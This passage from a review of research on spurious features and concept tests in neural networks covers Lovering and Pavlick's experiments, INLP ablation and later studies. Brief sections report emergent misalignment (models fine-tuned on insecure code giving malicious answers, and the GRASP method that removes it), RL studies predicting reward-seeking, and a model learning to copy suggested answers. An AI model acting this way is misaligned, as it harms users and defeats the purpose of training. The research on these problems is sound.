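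Pre-training makes almost no difference when *c* or γ is very large. With *c* = 100 and the other settings as before, √*k* is 400 for the unused dimension and 401 for the pre-trained one, so the penalties on them differ by only about 0.25%. The first-layer weights start so large that pre-training barely changes them in relative terms. Pre-training also makes almost no difference when λ approaches −1 and γ approaches 0. It then has almost no effect on the first layer, and fine-tuning favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients, whether or not pre-training used those coefficients.

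To test whether this holds in deep networks, Anguita and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in an image dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random splits. Larger initial weights made the fine-tuned network generalize worse, as predicted. Smaller initial weights in the early layers helped, although the individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. The paper doesn't test MDL or spurious features. It offers a possible mechanism for the 2021 result, but it is not known whether that mechanism operates in BERT.

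### Larger language models

Research on current language models has mostly moved from grammar judgments to the side effects of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, while DPO and KTO also use bad answers and train the model to favour the good ones. The researchers planted a misleading pattern, such as a needless date in every good answer, in either 10% or 90% of the training data.

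Across 162 trained models, accuracy often fell at 90%, though in some arithmetic tasks it rose slightly. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about a document, with accuracies of roughly 40–48% against 30–34% in some of those tasks. The study varies the training evidence, as Lovering and colleagues did, but a training pair without the pattern need not be a counterexample to it, so the study's percentages are not *s*-only rates. Shuieh and colleagues did not measure extractability either. Differences in extractability might explain why the results vary so much between tasks, but nobody has tested this.

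Other researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat this malicious persona as a spurious feature that happened to accompany the task. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the direction that dominates the change in each set of weights. It then starts again from the original model and blocks further learning along those directions, while keeping whatever the pre-trained model already had there.

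In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% of coherent responses to zero, while the rate of insecure code, which was the task, fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. A third model, trained on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, drifted less than half as far to the right on other political topics as it did without GRASP. The method assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and more strongly than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this when the pairing of trait and task is surprising under the pre-trained model. Surprise differs from extractability, and a persona is a property of the answers rather than the input, so the study addresses the same question as the 2021 work but does not test its hypothesis.

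The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a behaviour's initial frequency better predicts how the behaviour changes during reinforcement learning when combined with how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. This pairing resembles that of extractability and evidence, but a behaviour's frequency does not measure how easily a model can detect a feature.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that earn reward in many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what will be rewarded and doing it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model. With enough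 variety, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was very rare at the start. Both works concern general strategies rather than two features that compete within one task.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2021 evidence experiment is in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026). They trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and put a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test, even when half of their training prompts contradicted this shortcut. One explanation, in line with the extractability hypothesis, is that copying a letter is much easier for such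 a small model than multiplying, but Soubki and colleagues did not measure how easily the model could learn either one.

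## The 2022 experiment: unit tests for concepts

The studies so far treat a feature as a property of the input and ask whether a network uses it. Lovering and Pavlick tested for concepts instead, with criteria from Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, which defends the view that people think in symbols that combine into larger symbols. Fodor set five conditions:

| Fodor's condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Concepts act as causes and effects in the mind | Causal |
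| Concepts apply to things in the world | Grounded |
| Concepts are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, which get their content from these parts | Token of type, modular |
| People learn many of their concepts | None |
| Different people can have the same concept | Grounded |

In programming, a unit test is a small check that one part of a program meets its specification. Lovering and Pavlick think a network must pass all four of their tests to have concepts in Fodor's sense, but that passing them is not enough. They wrote no test for learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

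In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized neural networks as models of the mind. They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but did not say how to recognize one that does. Lovering and Pavlick list the operations that a symbolic system supports and check whether the network supports them too. The network can store information in any form, just as two calculators can both add correctly while storing numbers differently. The tests examine the network's internal vectors only to see what a classifier can read from them and what happens when someone changes them.

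### The images and the networks

The images show simple shapes and belong to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy outlines). These eight options are the atomic concepts, and the 18 classes are the composite concepts, with 1,000 training images each. A dax consists of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout, while a "blick" differs from it in shape and a "slup" in layout. Lovering and Pavlick chose synthetic images so that they would know the true structure of every class, which they would not know for photographs of cats.

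The system under test has four functions:

- `encode` turns an image into a vector.
- `predict` turns the vector into a class name.
- `has_concept` reads an atomic concept, such as "oval", from the vector.
- `ablate` removes the part of the vector that it takes to encode a concept.

Lovering and Pavlick used five networks as `encode`. Three were pre-trained and left unchanged: a ResNet trained to label ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet and a vision transformer from CLIP, both trained on captioned images. They trained the other two, a ResNet and a small four-layer network, from scratch on their own images. Both `predict` and `has_concept` are linear classifiers, and `has_concept` is a probing classifier of the kind earlier researchers used on BERT.

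The LUNAR Lab trained `has_concept` and `ablate` on some classes and tested them on others to see whether a concept stays the same across classes. A slice is a set of classes that differ in only one respect. For example, the dax, the slup and the "surp" form a slice for layout because all three have clean ovals and differ only in how they are arranged. In the "1 slice" setting, the layout probe learns from three such classes and is then tested on layouts of rectangles and polygons. In the "N-1 slices" setting, it learns from 15 classes and is tested on only three new ones.

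### Are the answers grounded?

A system passes the grounding test if it names each image correctly and its answer changes when a relevant property of the image changes. Lovering and Pavlick sampled 1,000 random sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 classes, so two images from the same set differ only in the properties that define their classes. The models named about 98% of the images correctly.

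Because this was so easy, they made a harder version in which each class had its own colour. In one condition, 99% of the training images in each class had that colour. Colour was then a spurious feature, and the test images broke its link with the class. The pre-trained models still classified 75% of the test images correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. When the colour matched the class in every training image, so that the data contained no counterexamples, the models still followed the defining properties about half the time.

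The drop from 98% to 75% shows that colour influenced many answers even though the training data contained exceptions. These exceptions were more informative than those in the 2021 English test, because a blue image of a normally red class shows both that class without its usual colour and blue without the class it usually accompanies.

The pre-trained models did better than those trained from scratch. Lovering and Pavlick interpret this as an inductive bias for shape over colour, in line with their 2021 finding that pre-training can supply useful biases. However, the models also differed in training, since the pre-trained networks kept their old weights while the others learned from the new images. Lovering and Pavlick also did not measure the extractability of colour or shape, so the result is consistent with the 2021 hypothesis but does not test it.

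They also argue that the drop does not count against symbolic concepts, because a system with explicit symbols can make the same mistake. Suppose such a system reads shapes correctly 99% of the time and has learned that 99% of daxes are red and 99% of blicks are blue. It then sees a red blick. The shape favours "blick" by about 200 to 1, but the colour favours "dax" by about 1,700 to 1, so if the system weighs the evidence by probability, it answers "dax". It has represented the shape correctly but given too much weight to the colour, and Fodor's conditions do not specify how a system should weigh its concepts.

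The word "grounded" also needs qualifying. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to classify new images. The most common answer matched the intended label only 63% of the time, and people regularly confused clean and fuzzy outlines. Lovering and Pavlick reply that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. This is a fair defence of studying the networks' concepts, but the 98% figure measures agreement with the people who designed the images, so it is weaker evidence that the networks share concepts with people in general.

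### Does a concept stay the same across classes?

If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference, an example from Fodor and Pylyshyn, works only if "rabbits" stands for the same thing both times. Similarly, "vertical" should be the same concept in a picture of ovals as in a picture of rectangles. The token-of-type test therefore requires one fixed detector for "vertical" to work in both.

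On the classes used for training, `has_concept` was more than 99% accurate for every network. On new classes, it was around 75% accurate with one slice and more accurate with N-1 slices. Chance is 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke. Lovering and Pavlick count this as a pass because a probe trained on "vertical" with only one shape cannot easily separate the properties of the vector that belong to "vertical" from those that belong to the combination. The improvement with more slices supports this explanation. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn required the two uses of a concept to be identical, not just similar, and a detector that is wrong on a quarter of new images does not establish that they are identical.

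### Can one concept be removed without damaging the others?

The modularity test checks whether one concept in a network can be changed without affecting the others, just as a speaker who understands "John loves Mary" can replace "John" with "Joe" and leave the rest of the sentence intact. For example, Lovering and Pavlick ablated all three layouts together, then checked that `has_concept` could no longer detect the layout but could still detect the shape and the stroke. They required more than 75% accuracy on the remaining concepts, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

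All five networks largely passed. The results varied more with one slice, where removing the layout sometimes also damaged the shape. In the CLIP transformer, accuracy on the ablated layout was slightly above chance with one slice and far below chance with N-1 slices. The low score meets the test's requirement but is odd, because a classifier with no information about layout should be right about a third of the time.

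### Do the concepts affect the answers?

The causal test applies the same ablation but measures `predict` instead of `has_concept`. Without layout information, the system should still distinguish a dax from a blick, because they differ in shape, but it should confuse a dax with a slup. Its accuracy on layout should therefore fall to 33%.

Every network failed, with accuracy on the ablated concept staying far above chance in both slice settings, for old and new classes. Both `has_concept` and `predict` read the same ablated vector, so some information about the layout must have remained in a form that only `predict` could use.

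The ablation method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For a concept with two values, such as clean and fuzzy, it first trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. This classifier has a vector of weights *w* and decides by the sign of *w*·*x* (leaving aside a constant). INLP then removes from every vector *x* the part that points along *w*:

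*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*

Now *w*·*x*′ = 0 for every image, so this classifier is useless. But another classifier may find the same concept in a different direction, so INLP trains a new one on the changed vectors and repeats the step.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows how one step can produce the observed result. Let a fuzzy image have the vector (1, 1) and a clean one (−1, −1), so that each coordinate holds a full copy of the stroke. Suppose the probe has learned to use the first coordinate, with *w* = (1, 0), while `predict` uses the second. The ablation changes the vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe now outputs 0 for both images and can't distinguish them, but `predict` still outputs 1 and −1 and makes no errors.

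The example depends on the two classifiers using different copies. A probe with *w* = (1, 1) would have erased both. Different copies are plausible here because `has_concept` and `ablate` were trained to distinguish one property on some of the classes, while `predict` was trained to identify all 18 classes. The example also shows a weakness in the modularity test. If `has_concept` uses nearly the same direction as the classifier inside INLP, it will fail after the ablation whether or not other copies remain.

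### Three explanations of the failure

The first explanation is redundant coding, as in the example. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes the same problem in language models. If a representation contains two copies of a sentence's grammar and the model uses only one, editing the other changes nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the model does not use grammar.

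Lovering and Pavlick suggest a second possibility, that the networks encode composite concepts separately as well as atomic ones, and that `predict` uses only the composites. For example, a network could represent four classes, two horizontal and two vertical, with one coordinate each. An image of the first class would have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). The layout direction is *w* = (1, 1, −1, −1), and removing it gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The horizontal and vertical images now have the same average vector, so a linear probe can no longer separate the layouts. But each class's own coordinate is still the largest, so a classifier that picks the largest coordinate still identifies every class correctly. The real networks must encode atomic concepts too, or the probes would not have worked on new classes.

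This possibility matters most for Fodor's theory. If "horizontal oval" is a symbol independent of "oval", the network lacks the structure that Fodor requires. If the network builds the composite from "oval" and "horizontal", the theory may still hold. The ablation cannot distinguish these cases because it changes only the network's final output, after any composite would have been built.

The third explanation is that the ablation was too weak. Lovering and Pavlick report results after a single step of INLP, but Ravfogel and colleagues had found that one step is often not enough. They used 35 steps to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender in word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, and a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

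Running more steps did not fix the test, because accuracy then fell for all concepts, including those that should have stayed intact. Repeated projection may be the cause. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection shortens the vectors, which eventually shrink to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single, better-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 steps of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less, so it is reasonable to repeat the causal test with a better tool. Lovering and Pavlick likewise note that `ablate` is part of the system under test, so the same network might pass with a different version of it.

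They also looked inside the networks for the missing causal link between parts and whole. If a network builds "dax" from its parts, the parts should appear in earlier layers than the whole, and mistakes about the parts should lead to mistakes about the whole. To test this, they trained probes for the atomic concepts at each layer, and a separate classifier for the 18 classes.

The overall accuracies fit this idea. The classes became readable only after their parts did, and for most networks the class accuracy was close to what the combined probes would give. But the individual mistakes did not fit. When the probes mistook a dax's ovals for rectangles, the class classifier should have output "blick", yet in most networks the probes and the class classifier agreed little until the final layer. This disagreement is inconclusive, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge. If a layer contains no information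 about shape, both may be guessing, and two guesses will often differ even if they rely on the same representation.

### Later evidence

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts of a network's weights instead of directions in its vectors, and measured the effect on the network's own answers. They did this partly because separate classifiers such as `has_concept` can make it unclear what causes the network's behavior.

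Lepori and colleagues trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network therefore had to check both "inside" and "contact". After training, they froze the weights and searched for a small subset that could check "inside" but not "contact". They then deleted this subset from the full network. If the network handles the two checks separately, the deletion should impair its ability to check "inside" but leave its ability to check "contact" largely intact.

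The researchers ran three image tasks on two kinds of ResNet, and two grammar tasks on a small BERT. Most of the networks solved their tasks almost perfectly. A vision transformer never reached 90%, so they left it out. In all 16 combinations of network, task and check, the subset did significantly better on its own check than on the other. The deletion, the causal part of the experiment, had a significantly uneven effect in only eight of the 16. In the task that combined number and contact, for instance, the standard ResNet seemed to have a compact part for contact, while its handling of number was more spread out. Pre-training made the separation more consistent in BERT but did not clearly help the ResNets.

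As a control, Lepori and colleagues repeated the search in networks with random weights. Three of the six results for the standard ResNet did not differ significantly from this control. The control may also be too lenient, because the team chose the search settings that gave the clearest separation in each trained network and reused them for the random networks, instead of choosing the best settings for those too.

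The study shows that some networks have separate parts that affect their answers, which is the kind of evidence the 2022 test did not find. It does not overturn the earlier result, because the networks and tasks were different, and a separate part of the weights is not the same as a separate concept in a vector.

The 2022 tests also left out order. A dax is horizontal and oval and clean, and the order of these properties makes no difference, whereas swapping the two nouns in "the lawyer followed the judge" changes the meaning. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied structures of this second kind. (McCoy and Tal Linzen, another of its authors, also worked on the entailment study.) They describe a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "lawyer", in roles, such as "subject". Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a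 vector *r*, and they approximate the network's representation by

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the filler to its role. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* fit the result to the network's vectors. "Lawyer" then has different representations as subject and as object, both built from the same filler.

The formula worked well for vectors from seven language models. In the most detailed test, the researchers replaced the input representations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the formula's output. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original.

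They then tested causation directly by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. To check that the formula had not just memorized each pair, they fitted it again with some pairs left out. It handled the missing pairs better than a strong baseline in every task except arithmetic.

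When the researchers edited only the representation of the word they wanted to change, changes of filler still worked almost as well, but changes of role worked much less often. To change a word's role reliably, they also had to edit the representations of other words. Information about structure was therefore spread over several places in this model, so an edit to one could miss the rest. This makes redundant coding a more plausible explanation for the failed 2022 test, although a large language model may differ from a ResNet in this respect.

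McCoy and colleagues give a much more positive answer to the causal question than the 2022 study did, but for different models and tasks. They also had to propose the roles themselves. Neither they nor Lepori and colleagues repeated the test on the 18 image classes, so why those five networks failed is still unknown.

The new results also don't settle what counts as a symbol. McCoy and colleagues conclude from the imperfect success rate that networks approximate symbolic systems without fully implementing them. Pavlick and four co-authors, including Griffiths and Lake, take a related position in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They argue that symbols remain useful for describing the problems that minds and networks solve, but that symbol-like behaviour is no longer good evidence that the underlying process uses symbols. They also say that researchers still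 need a theory of when one kind of system implements another, the question that Fodor and Pylyshyn left open in 1988.
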